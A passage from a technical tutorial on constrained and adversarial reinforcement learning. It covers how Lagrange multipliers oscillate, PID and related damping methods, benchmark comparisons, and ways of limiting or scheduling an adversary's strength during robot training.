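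The reference is ready to move once the policy's divergence from it has levelled off and the policy has stopped getting harder for new adversaries to beat. If the return is still oscillating, waiting for at least one full oscillation avoids the failure in the table above, where the reference moved every 10 steps. The policy should also pass a test without the adversary before it becomes the reference, because the constraint will discourage the next round of training from correcting any faults it has.

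It helps to keep the original reference after replacing it, because the divergence from the current reference drops to zero each time the reference moves. Only the divergence from the original shows how far the policy has drifted in total. If the original has behaviour that must survive, such as a language model's refusals, a weak permanent penalty on divergence from it can be added to a stronger penalty on divergence from the moving reference. This brings back a little of the error that moving the reference was meant to remove, but it limits how far repeated moves can carry the policy.

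## Setting a Lagrange multiplier without making training oscillate

A Lagrange multiplier is an adjustable weight that penalises the policy for a measured quantity that the constraint limits. The multiplier and the policy each respond to a slightly outdated version of the other, so adjusting the multiplier can itself make training oscillate, in addition to any oscillation between the agent and its opponent.

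### The training loop

The limit and the cost estimate have to use the same unit, which is easy to get wrong when costs are discounted. Suppose a robot may touch hazards 25 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. If the contacts are spread evenly and the discount factor is 0.99, their discounted sum is only 2.5. A limit of 25 on the discounted cost would therefore allow ten times as many contacts as intended. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) avoids this by updating the multiplier from the undiscounted total cost of each episode.

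Each iteration then starts by running the current policy and averaging its cost over fresh episodes. Old episodes from a replay buffer reflect the cost of earlier policies, so using them adds to the delay already in the process. Fresh estimates are noisy, though. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 25, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 5.6.

The usual rule for the multiplier, which OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation gives, is called dual ascent:

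$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta_\lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d),\; 0\big)$$

where $J_C$ is the measured cost, $d$ the limit and $\eta_\lambda$ the multiplier's step size. OmniSafe warns that the method is sensitive to both $\eta_\lambda$ and the starting value of $\lambda$. If either is too large the agent may earn little reward, and if either is too small it may break the limit.

The policy update uses the return minus $\lambda$ times the cost. A large $\lambda$ can produce very large gradients, so Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda = 9$, the reward gets a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9, instead of 1 and 9. TRPO doesn't need this correction, because its trust region already fixes the step size.

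They also train separate critics for reward and cost. A single critic for the combined reward $r - \lambda c$ becomes outdated whenever $\lambda$ changes. If the expected future cost is 10 and $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 3, that critic's estimate is off by 20.

Implementations differ in whether they update the multiplier or the policy first. Stooke and colleagues update the multiplier first, so the policy update uses its new value. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) updates the policy first, then the multiplier using the old policy's cost, which has the same effect as updating both at once.

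### Why the price and the policy circle

The smallest example has a single number $x$ that is both the reward and the cost, with a limit of $d$ on the cost. The best choice is obviously $x = d$. The Lagrangian is $x - \lambda(x-d)$, so with both step sizes at 0.1 and the multiplier above zero, simultaneous updates are

$$x' = x + 0.1\,(1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda' = \lambda + 0.1\,(x-d)$$

The resting point is $x = d$, $\lambda = 1$. If we measure $x$ and $\lambda$ from this point, the equations become those of the product game $f = xy$, with the multiplier as the opponent. As before, $x$ and $\lambda$ spiral outwards if we update them simultaneously, and circle at a roughly constant distance if we update them in turn.

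Suppose training starts at $x = d + 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. After about 140 simultaneous steps, the swings are large enough to push $\lambda$ to zero, where the rule stops it from falling further. From then on, $x$ cycles between about 1.3 below the limit and 1.1 above it. The floor on the multiplier keeps the run from diverging, so a real run can violate its limit periodically throughout training without any other sign of failure.

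The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and starts to fall only once the cost is back at the limit. By then the multiplier is far too high, so the cost falls below the limit. Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag in deep reinforcement learning, on a task where a four-legged robot has to press buttons.

Fixing the multiplier does not solve the toy problem. $x$ increases forever at $\lambda = 0.99$, decreases forever at $\lambda = 1.01$, and stays at its starting value at $\lambda = 1$. The example shows that a tiny error in $\lambda$ can matter, although real tasks are usually less sensitive because extra return becomes harder to gain as the constrained quantity rises.

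### Proportional and derivative terms

In the language of control engineering, dual ascent is integral control. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it responds to how long the cost has been too high but not directly to how high it is now. Stooke and colleagues add the other two terms of a standard PID controller:

$$\lambda = \max\big(K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial,\; 0\big)$$

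Here $\Delta$ is the current cost minus the limit; $I$ is the sum of past values of $\Delta$, floored at zero; and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term.

The proportional term $K_P\Delta$ raises the multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes the increase as the cost falls. In the toy example with $K_P = 1$ and $K_I = 0.1$, the oscillation shrinks by a factor of about 0.954 per step. From the same start, with the accumulated part of the multiplier at 1, $x$ dips once to 0.17 below the limit and stays within 0.04 of it after about 60 steps.

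With simultaneous updates, the swings shrink only if $K_P$ is larger than $K_I$. If the multiplier updates first, any positive $K_P$ damps them unless it is so large that each correction overshoots, but a small $K_P$ damps them slowly.

The integral term is still necessary because a proportional term alone sets the multiplier to zero when the cost is exactly at its limit. The policy would therefore settle above the limit, at whatever violation makes the multiplier large enough.

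The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the constraint is violated. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost has just risen from 10 to 18. With $K_P = 0.05$, $K_D = 0.1$ and an integral term of zero, the proportional term contributes −0.35 and the derivative term +0.8, so the multiplier is already 0.45. Because the derivative term ignores falls in cost, it never slows a recovery. However, it reacts to noise. Stooke and colleagues smooth both the derivative and proportional terms.

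Raising $K_I$ also reduces the swings. In the toy example, for the same initial error in the multiplier, a hundredfold increase makes the swings in cost a tenth as large and ten times as frequent. But the multiplier then reacts sharply to every noisy estimate.

### What the controller achieved in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged machine with 12 joints. With plain dual ascent, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. On Doggo's button task at $K_I = 0.01$, adding $K_P = 1$ damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200.

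In a sweep over a wide range of $K_I$ on Doggo's harder goal task, with four runs per setting, plain dual ascent behaved as the toy example predicts. A higher $K_I$ reduced the swings in cost and eventually removed them, but also lowered the return. With a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1, most oscillations became indistinguishable from noise once $K_I$ exceeded 0.0001, and the return stayed fairly high until $K_I$ reached about 0.1, which left a roughly thousandfold range of usable settings.

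They also added up the violations over each training run. In four environments, the proportional term reduced this total for all values of $K_I$ below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated. On the button task, plain dual ascent with $K_I = 0.1$ controlled the cost by swinging the multiplier between extremes, which probably explains its lower return. The proportional version at $K_I = 0.001$ held the multiplier steady enough for the robot to keep learning its task.

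In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) found much less benefit from the PID multiplier. On three tasks, they saw no significant difference in performance between it and a plain Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. The table shows costs from their training data alongside those of unconstrained TRPO.

| Task | Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
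|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (robot arm) | No constraint | 18.2 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| | Plain multiplier | 6.4 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| | PID multiplier | 5.7 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Point robot, goal | No constraint | 16.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| | Plain multiplier | 19.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| | PID multiplier | 18.2 | 52.0 | 59.8 |
| Car robot, goal | No constraint | 19.9 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| | Plain multiplier | 16.7 | 51.0 | 64.1 |
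| | PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48.0 | 83.0 |

The point and car tasks are poor tests of a multiplier because Sootla and colleagues set the cost limit at about the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, which left the multiplier almost nothing to correct. On Reacher, where the limit of 10 did require a change, the PID version had a lower mean cost and fewer high-cost episodes, but none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

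The two papers also measure different things. Stooke and colleagues mainly count constraint violations during training. Sootla and colleagues agree that PID makes training steadier, but object that the finished policies are about equally good. For somebody who will deploy only the last policy, damping matters mainly because it makes training less likely to stop at a bad point in the cycle.

The multiplier limits only the average cost, so no controller can fix the high-cost episodes that appear in the percentiles. On the point task, the average was 18 to 19, but one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté RL adds the remaining cost allowance to the state and replaces the reward with a penalty once an episode has used up its allowance. It has no multiplier, and so no second opponent. On the point task, its mean cost was 0.2, and 99% of episodes had zero cost. Its task score was 2.77,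 against 2.96 for the plain multiplier, a difference well within the spread. Its drawbacks are that the policy needs an extra input for each constraint and that, in a few episodes, policies stayed safe by largely not doing the task.

### Fixed and automatic multipliers compared

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed multiplier could replace an automatic one, which can be hard to stabilise. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (originally titled *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*) reports their 2,480 training runs. They first trained PPO with each of 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, on eight tasks with ten seeds each. From these runs they estimated the best fixed multiplier for each cost limit, then compared it with dual ascent and a PID multiplier at two limits per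 task, giving 16 comparisons.

| Multiplier | Average cost within the limit | Best return among methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Dual ascent | 12 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| PID | 9 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

No method met the limit in the remaining comparison. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking can change with the cost limit, even within one task.

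Fixed multipliers performed poorly even though they were chosen by a search that nobody would normally run. One reason may be the shape of the trade-off between return and cost. The best multiplier for a given cost limit depends on how much extra return the agent could gain from another unit of cost. Where that rate is nearly constant, the same multiplier suits a wide range of costs, so setting it does not determine which of them training reaches, as in the toy example. On a button-pressing task with an almost constant rate, the best fixed multiplier for a limit of 25 produced a cost of only 14.

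The PID results need more caution because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$ and no derivative term. By the paper's equations, a cost 10 above the limit would add only 0.001 to the multiplier through the proportional term, compared with 2.5 at the gain of 0.25 that Stooke and colleagues used. The integral term is also slow. A constant excess of 10 would raise the multiplier by 1.75 over all 1,750 updates, whereas dual ascent had a step size of 0.035, which is 350 times $K_I$.

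On a navigation task, the PID multiplier seems to have hardly moved. When the limit fell from 25 to 10, the cost fell from 25.5 to 9.1 with dual ascent, but only from 30.8 to 27.5 with PID. The study is therefore good evidence that a PID multiplier can fail with unsuitable gains, but it provides little evidence about whether a proportional term of useful strength helps.

### Building the correction into the policy's objective

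The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective:

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C - d) - \frac{\rho}{2}\,(J_C - d)^2$$

The gradient of the last two terms is the cost gradient multiplied by $\lambda + \rho\,(J_C - d)$. The policy therefore responds to an effective multiplier that includes a proportional term with gain $\rho$, while the stored multiplier $\lambda$ changes as slowly as before. In the toy example, $\rho = 1$ gives exactly the same damping as $K_P = 1$. For an upper limit on cost, the penalty normally switches off when the effective multiplier would become negative, so it does not push a safe policy's cost back up to the limit.

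The two methods differ slightly when cost is a curved function of the policy's weights. Stooke and colleagues point out that the quadratic penalty then adds a term that may reduce the damping, while the PID rule leaves the policy's objective unchanged.

CSPO adjusts the strength of the penalty to how steeply the cost changes. If $g$ is the violation and $\nabla g$ its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, the nearest point that meets the limit is roughly $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$ away. Belouadah and colleagues therefore use an effective multiplier of

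$$\lambda + \frac{\alpha\,\max(g,0)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. Suppose the cost is 2 above its limit and $\alpha = 0.5$. If the gradient has length 4, the limit is about 0.5 away and the additional multiplier is 0.0625. If the gradient has length 0.5, the limit is 4 away and the additional multiplier is 4. A fixed $\rho$ would have been too strong for the steep case or too weak for the flat one.

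The extra term is zero whenever the policy is within its limit, so it leaves the solution of the constrained problem unchanged and damps only the half of the cycle in which the cost is too high. A PID controller can act on both halves. Belouadah and colleagues report that, on navigation and locomotion tasks, CSPO recovers faster from violations and earns more return within the limit than earlier penalty and multiplier methods. Their implementation clips and smooths the estimated weight, which is sensible because a very small gradient would otherwise produce a huge correction.

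### A moving target for the cost

At the start of training the cost is often far above its limit, and the integral term accumulates a large sum before the policy has had time to react. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit. If the cost starts at $J_0$ and is initially constant, the target is

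$$r(t) = d + (J_0 - d)\,(1 + c\,t)\,e^{-c\,t}$$

where $c$ sets the speed. For a limit of 25, an initial cost of 60 and $c = 0.1$, the target is 51 after 10 units of time, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. The method deliberately permits violations early on, in the hope of avoiding larger or repeated ones later.

The other half of the method, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), is an observer that estimates how the cost would be changing if the multiplier had no effect. The controller then compensates for that estimate. With the observer written out, the multiplier becomes

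$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)\,e + \omega k_p \int e\,dt + (k_d + \omega)\,\dot e - \ddot r, \qquad e = J_C - r$$

where $k_p$ and $k_d$ are the controller's gains and $\omega$ is the speed of the observer. If the target stays at the limit, $\ddot r$ is zero and this is simply a PID controller. The new ingredients are thus the moving target and a rule for choosing the gains.

Zhang and colleagues compared plain, PID and ADRC multipliers on two driving tasks, using four learning algorithms. PPO and TRPO learn only from recent data, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse old experience. The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost was above its limit.

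| Algorithm and task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68 ± 19 | 62 ± 11 | 42 ± 15 |
| TRPO, pushing a box | 55 ± 7 | 45 ± 3 | 29 ± 4 |
| DDPG, pushing a box | 66 ± 5 | 52 ± 0.1 | 47 ± 2 |
| TD3, pushing a box | 81 ± 6 | 70 ± 10 | 41 ± 9 |
| PPO, racecar to goal | 81 ± 19 | 72 ± 25 | 47 ± 22 |
| TRPO, racecar to goal | 64 ± 23 | 49 ± 15 | 34 ± 8 |
| DDPG, racecar to goal | 71 ± 9 | 72 ± 4 | 68 ± 6 |
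| TD3, racecar to goal | 75 ± 2 | 73 ± 6 | 71 ± 3 |

ADRC has the lowest figure in every row. The clearest improvements are on the box-pushing task, particularly with TRPO and TD3. It makes almost no difference for DDPG and TD3 on the racecar task. PID also beats the plain multiplier in seven of the eight rows, although often by less than the spread.

The abstract claims reductions relative to PID of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in violation size and 67% in average cost. These figures match the best setting in a sweep over $k_p$ for PPO on the racecar task. In the table above, the reduction for the same algorithm and task is 35%.

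Another experiment removed parts of the method, using PPO on the racecar task. The cost exceeded its limit 79% of the time under PID and 33% of the time under the full method. Removing the moving target raised the full method's figure to 65%, and removing what appears to be the observer raised it to 54%. Without the moving target, the method is mathematically a PID controller with different gains, so its advantage over the PID baseline suggests that the baseline was not well tuned. The moving target still accounts for much of the improvement.

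The evidence on finished policies comes from swimming and hopping robots. On the swimmer with TRPO, replacing PID with ADRC raised the average return from 28.7 to 36.3 and reduced the violation rate from 38% to 12%. With PPO, it reduced the violation rate from 28% to 14% and left the return almost unchanged.

Choosing $\omega$ automatically may not be very reliable. The method estimates a safe minimum for $\omega$ from the largest observed ratio of changes in the cost's acceleration to changes in the cost. If two consecutive cost estimates are nearly equal, that ratio becomes very large, and $\omega$ would stay high because the rule takes the maximum. A high $\omega$ also strengthens the derivative term, which is the most sensitive to noise.

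### A separate price for each state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight everywhere. If safety has to hold in every state, that weight can be too high in safe places and too low near hazards. A multiplier network takes the state as input and outputs a weight for it. However, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training such a network by dual ascent makes oscillations worse.

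Changing the network's weights changes the multiplier in many states at once. An excessive multiplier near a wall can spread to a safe corridor beside it, and when the policy stops visiting a hazard, later updates may erase the correct multiplier there. The network also distorts step sizes. Suppose the multiplier in each state is one shared weight times a feature of the state, and the feature is 1 in one state and 10 in another. A gradient step for a violation in the second state then changes that state's multiplier 100 times as much as a step for an equal violation in the first state changes the first state's multiplier.

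Their remedy, ALaM, first calculates the price that each state should have next:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(\lambda(s) + \rho\,F(s),\; 0\big)$$

where $F(s)$ measures future violations starting from state $s$ and $\rho$ is the strength of a quadratic penalty. It then trains the network to predict these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. If a state has a price of 0.5, a violation of 0.2 and $\rho = 2$, its target is 0.9 whatever the network's gradient happens to be. The quadratic penalty also gives the policy an immediate correction, as it does with a single multiplier.

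One standard choice of $F$ is the discounted number of future violations, which can never be negative. The target then never falls, so nothing directly lowers a multiplier that noise has pushed too high. A measure that becomes negative in states with a safety margin would avoid this.

Zhang and colleagues report that soft actor-critic with ALaM was safer, earned higher returns and trained more steadily than earlier methods. They also tried an existing augmented Lagrangian method, APPO, with multiplier networks. It only partly reduced the oscillations and often lowered task performance, which suggests that the quadratic penalty is not enough without the change in how the multiplier network learns.

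### What theory guarantees about the last policy

Spoor and colleagues trace the justification for dual ascent to two earlier results. The first is that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, so in principle solving the dual problem of choosing the multiplier also solves the constrained problem. The second is that dual ascent converges to the best multiplier if the policy and its critic learn much faster than the multiplier.

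Neither condition is enough in the toy example. There is no duality gap, but the players still circle. Reducing the multiplier's step size from 0.1 to 0.001 lengthens each circuit from 63 steps to about 630, and the players still do not settle. The second result needs the policy to reach a best response at each value of the multiplier, but here $x$ diverges at every value except 1, so there is no best response to reach.

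Some curvature in the return changes this. If the return falls away from a straight line by $\tfrac{a}{2}(x-d)^2$, the swings shrink whenever

$$a + K_P > K_I$$

with simultaneous updates and small enough steps. A slow multiplier makes the right side small, and a proportional term or quadratic penalty makes the left side large. This explains why dual ascent works well on some tasks and oscillates on others with the same settings. Slowness has a cost too, as Stooke and colleagues note, because the policy can go through many iterations of violations before the price is high enough.

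Regularisation provides damping even without curvature. Spoor and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues that regularises the Lagrangian to guarantee safety beyond the usual long-run convergence. In the toy example, adding $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lambda^2$ to the objective that the multiplier minimises damps the circling but moves the resting point, as a reference penalty on one player does. With $\tau = 0.2$ the resting point becomes $x = d + 0.2$, a permanent violation. In general the violation is $\tau$ times the multiplier's final value, so lowering the limit by that amount would correct it if the final value were known in advance.

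Optimistic updates avoid the shift. Each player replaces its current gradient $g_k$ with $2g_k - g_{k-1}$, which extrapolates from the last change. When both players do this in the toy example, the distance falls by about 40% in 100 steps and the resting point stays exactly at the limit. If only the multiplier uses optimistic updates, its steps add up to a PID rule with $K_P = K_I$. The proportional term can therefore also be understood as a forecast of the cost.

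The guarantees for the newer methods are narrower than general convergence of the last policy:

- For CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues show that the updates approach a point where the gradient is nearly zero and the violation is small. They assume smooth functions, bounded gradients and a policy that meets the limit with room to spare. The bound on the number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 64.
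- For ALaM, Zhang and colleagues prove that the multiplier converges under standard assumptions, and that any policy the sequence approaches is safe and optimal. Their derivation uses a deterministic policy and solves the policy problem fully at each round, which a neural network trained on samples can't do.
- For ADRC, Zhang and colleagues prove that the observer estimates disturbances more accurately than integral control. The theorem does not compare it with PID, and the analysis treats learning as a simplified control system with bounded disturbances.

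None of these results includes a learning adversary. In the toy example, if an adversary suddenly added 0.5 to the cost, the run would be 0.5 away from its new resting point and would start oscillating again. A damped multiplier can settle after such a jump if the next one comes much later. If the adversary improves at every update, the system may never get close enough to a resting point for guarantees that assume a fixed problem to be informative.

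### Choosing the gains

The correct multiplier depends on the scale of the rewards, as the weight of a reference penalty does, so gains tuned on one task rarely suit another without rescaling. Stooke and colleagues solve this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives the two equal influence. With this rescaling, training on the point robot's goal task was nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

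The scale of the cost still affects the controller's input. A robot's limit might be 25 contacts per episode, while a language-model attacker might have to keep unreadable prompts below 5% of its output. Exceeding these limits by 5 contacts and by one percentage point is a 20% violation in both cases, but the controller receives 5 for the robot and 0.01 for the attacker. With the same gains, the attacker's multiplier would move 500 times more slowly. Dividing each violation by its limit first makes the two inputs comparable.

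A reasonable starting point is a small integral gain and a clearly larger proportional gain, with smoothing over a few iterations. If the cost still swings and the multiplier lags it by a quarter of a cycle, the proportional gain is probably too low. If the multiplier jumps at every iteration while the average cost is steady, it is reacting to noise, and larger batches or a lower gain should help. A derivative term is worth adding only if the cost repeatedly overshoots its limit.

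In an adversarial run, the opponent could also cause these swings. Freezing the multiplier at its recent average while the adversary keeps learning shows which is responsible. If the regular swings stop, even if the cost then drifts slowly away from its limit, the multiplier was driving them. If they continue, they come from the interaction between the agent and the adversary, and tuning the multiplier more carefully won't remove them.

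## Limiting the adversary instead of the agent

Constraints on the agent's policy do little good when the adversary is so strong that every action fails, because training then has no better action to reinforce. An adversary can make the task harder and still leave some actions better than others. Suppose an adversary pushes a walker, which stays upright 90% of the time if it steps and 50% of the time if it stiffens. A harder push might lower these figures to 60% and 20%, but training would still reinforce stepping because it works more often.

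An agent facing an overwhelming adversary might occasionally succeed by luck, but it may not get enough attempts. Reddi and colleagues trained each robot for 200 iterations of five episodes, so a robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per episode could expect to succeed once in the whole run. In their experiments, adversarial training without a schedule did particularly badly on a pole-swinging task with sparse rewards, where the adversary could easily prevent the few events that earned a reward.

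### Fixed budgets

The simplest limit is a maximum force $f$, which changes the objective to

$$\max_\mu \min_{\nu:\,\lVert a^{\text{adversary}}\rVert \le f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

*Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021) defines the limit more generally, as a set of admissible disturbances. When the limit is a maximum force, $f$ is the only number to tune. Reddi and colleagues set it to 10 for a running quadruped and 0.0005 for an acrobot, a two-link pendulum that collapsed under larger forces.

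A single attack budget may also suit some states in an episode but not others. A push that a walker barely notices with both feet on the ground may knock it over in mid-stride. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adjusts the strength of the attack in each state, so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case and undisturbed returns remains achievable. If the undisturbed return is 100, the worst case is 20 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent must still be able to reach 60. The paper reports that intermediate values of $\alpha$ beat both fixed and random attack sizes over a wide range of test attacks, without harming performance when there is no attack. The method depends on a good estimate of the achievable return, which is hard to get early in training.

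### Limiting harm in proportion to force

A dissipation constraint has no fixed maximum force. It requires the harm from a disturbance to stay in proportion to the disturbance's size. The standard form in control theory is

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \;\le\; \kappa^2 \lVert w_t\rVert^2 - c_t$$

where $w_t$ is the push, $c_t$ is the cost at that step (such as how far the robot tilts) and $V$ is a non-negative quantity that works like stored energy. If we add this up over an episode, the total cost can be at most $V(s_0) + \kappa^2\sum_t\lVert w_t\rVert^2$. With $\kappa^2 = 10$, pushes whose squared sizes add up to 2 can contribute at most 20 to that bound. The number $\kappa$ limits how much the system amplifies a disturbance, as the $H_\infty$ norm did for the linear controllers earlier. If it is too small, no policy may satisfy the constraint, and if it is too large, the constraint hardly restricts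 anything.

Zhai and colleagues derived stability constraints of this kind for adversarial training. They report better robustness to environmental changes and more powerful adversaries in a physics simulator and a flight-control simulator. In their flight test on a real quadcopter, a policy trained in simulation outperformed a conventional PID controller. That test supports the whole system but does not compare the constraint with an ordinary force budget.

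Reddi and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it needs more knowledge of the system than they assumed. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) also objects to the additional tuning and computation that such constraints require. It replaces the constraint with a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{total cost}}{\text{total squared disturbance}}$$

When an adversary is scored by the cost it causes divided by its squared disturbance, a cost of 20 with a squared disturbance of 4 scores 5, while a cost of 8 with a squared disturbance of 1 scores 8. The adversary therefore gains more by pushing efficiently than by pushing as hard as possible. This works best if the cost is near zero when nothing pushes the robot, because otherwise the adversary could raise its score by hardly pushing at all.

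### Schedules for force and rationality

Engineers can start with a weak adversary and strengthen it during training instead of choosing one budget, which is called a curriculum. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) used the simplest version on a simulated racing car. The agent practised alone first, because it could not earn any reward when the adversary took part from the start. The two then took turns at full control of the car, the agent for $m$ steps and the adversary for $n$, so the adversary's budget was its share of the driving time.

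Increasing the adversary's force gradually avoids a sudden change when the adversary is introduced. One preset schedule in the experiments by Reddi and colleagues kept the force at zero for 40 iterations, then raised it linearly to full strength at iteration 160, whether or not the agent was keeping up.

Their own method, QARL, leaves the maximum force alone and starts with an adversary that chooses its pushes more randomly. It adds the entropy of both policies to the objective:

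$$\max_\mu \min_\nu\; J(\mu,\nu) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\mu) - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\nu)$$

As with magnetic mirror descent, the solution is a quantal response equilibrium. The adversary chooses each push with probability proportional to $e^{-J/\alpha}$, where $J$ is the agent's expected return after that push. Suppose the adversary has two pushes to choose from, one that lowers $J$ by 10 points and one that lowers it by 2. With $\alpha = 100$, it chooses the stronger push 52% of the time. With $\alpha = 4$ it does so 88% of the time, and with $\alpha = 1$ almost always. An adversary that chooses partly at random in this way has bounded rationality.

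QARL draws $\alpha$ from a probability distribution $p$ and moves that distribution towards zero under two constraints:

$$\min_p\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{target}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[J] \ge \xi, \quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}) \le \epsilon$$

The first constraint keeps the agent's return above a floor $\xi$. The second is a trust region of size $\epsilon$, which limits how fast the schedule can change the adversary. In the hopper run, the adversary became less random while the return was above the floor, and stayed the same or became more random while it was below. The adversary was still too random at the end of training when $\epsilon$ was too small, while too large an $\epsilon$ stalled the schedule because the adversary changed faster than the agent could adapt.

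The listed settings start $\alpha$ at an average of 0.05 and aim for 0.001. Unless the code rescales the rewards, an adversary at 0.05 is far from completely random. It would choose a push that lowers the agent's score by one more point about $e^{20}$ times as often, so it is random mainly among pushes with similar effects. The floor was also low, at 10 on the walker, where trained agents can score around 250, so it guarded against collapse but still allowed a large loss of performance.

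Reddi and colleagues tested 15 simulated tasks with ten seeds each. The table gives the percentage change relative to soft actor-critic trained without an adversary. For the performance test, they trained a new adversary against each frozen agent. For the robustness test, they used no adversary and changed properties such as mass and friction.

| Training method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
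| Alternating training, fixed force | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin training | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force raised on a preset schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force raised according to the agent's progress | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Raising the adversary's force as the agent improved did worse than keeping it fixed, so a schedule does not always help. QARL's advantage looks smaller in later work. On all four tasks in the September 2026 comparison by Wu and colleagues, its scores differed from those of ordinary alternating training by less than the spread between seeds. That comparison measured returns against new adversaries, so it did not test the larger gain that Reddi and colleagues reported for changed masses and friction.

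Researchers have continued to use schedules for other kinds of attack. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the budget as the size of a set of possible environments, and enlarges the set only after the agent has made enough progress. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) gradually increases the size of the errors an adversary adds to a drone's observations.

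### Rewarding attacks that a good agent could survive

An adversary can also have a reason to keep the task solvable. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, give it the objective

$$\max_\psi\; -\alpha\,R_{\text{agent}}(\psi) + (1-\alpha)\,V^*(\psi)$$

where $\psi$ sets the adversary's policy and $V^*$ is the best return that any agent could earn against it. To estimate $V^*$, they train a third policy, the oracle, against the current adversary.

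Suppose the adversary controls another car and has three options. It can block the road, so that every driver scores 0. It can force a tight merge, where the current agent scores 20 and an expert scores 80. Or it can leave the road clear, where the agent scores 90 and the expert 100. With $\alpha = 1$, the adversary blocks the road. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the options are worth 0, 30 and 5 to the adversary, so it chooses the tight merge, which is hard but solvable. It blocks the road whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 0.8 and leaves the road clear when $\alpha$ is below about 0.22.

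Huang and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated motorway merge. With the standard objective and three adversary updates for each agent update, the adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the main lane. The agent's reward fell to its minimum and stayed there. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a different update for the agent, the agent learned to merge and move quickly to the far lane. When the researchers varied the other car's aggressiveness, this agent scored much higher over five seeds than agents from either this baseline or ordinary training.

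In a second task, the adversary delayed a lunar lander's commands by up to ten steps. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well, 0.6 and 1 made the lander too cautious, and 0 left it fragile. An automatic rule that adjusts $\alpha$ to improve both parts of the adversary's objective did about as well as the best fixed values. The useful range seems narrow on this task, so the automatic rule may be worth using. The oracle may also introduce error, because if it fails to solve a difficult but solvable attack, the adversary gets too little reward for that attack and may stop using it.

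### An agent that anticipates the reply

The different update in the merging experiment comes from Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds. Here the agent is the leader, because it will have a fixed policy once engineers deploy it. The leader's gradient includes the way the follower's best reply changes. For a zero-sum return $f(x,y)$, with $x$ for the agent and $y$ for the adversary, it is

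$$\frac{df}{dx} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y}\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial y^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}$$

Suppose the agent chooses $x$ to maximise $f = xy + \tfrac12 y^2$ and the adversary chooses $y$ to minimise it. The second term penalises the adversary for large $y$, so its best reply is $y = -x$ and the equilibrium is at zero. At $x = y = 1$, the agent's ordinary gradient is $y = 1$, which moves it away from equilibrium, while its Stackelberg gradient is $-x = -1$, which moves it towards equilibrium even though the adversary has not yet responded.

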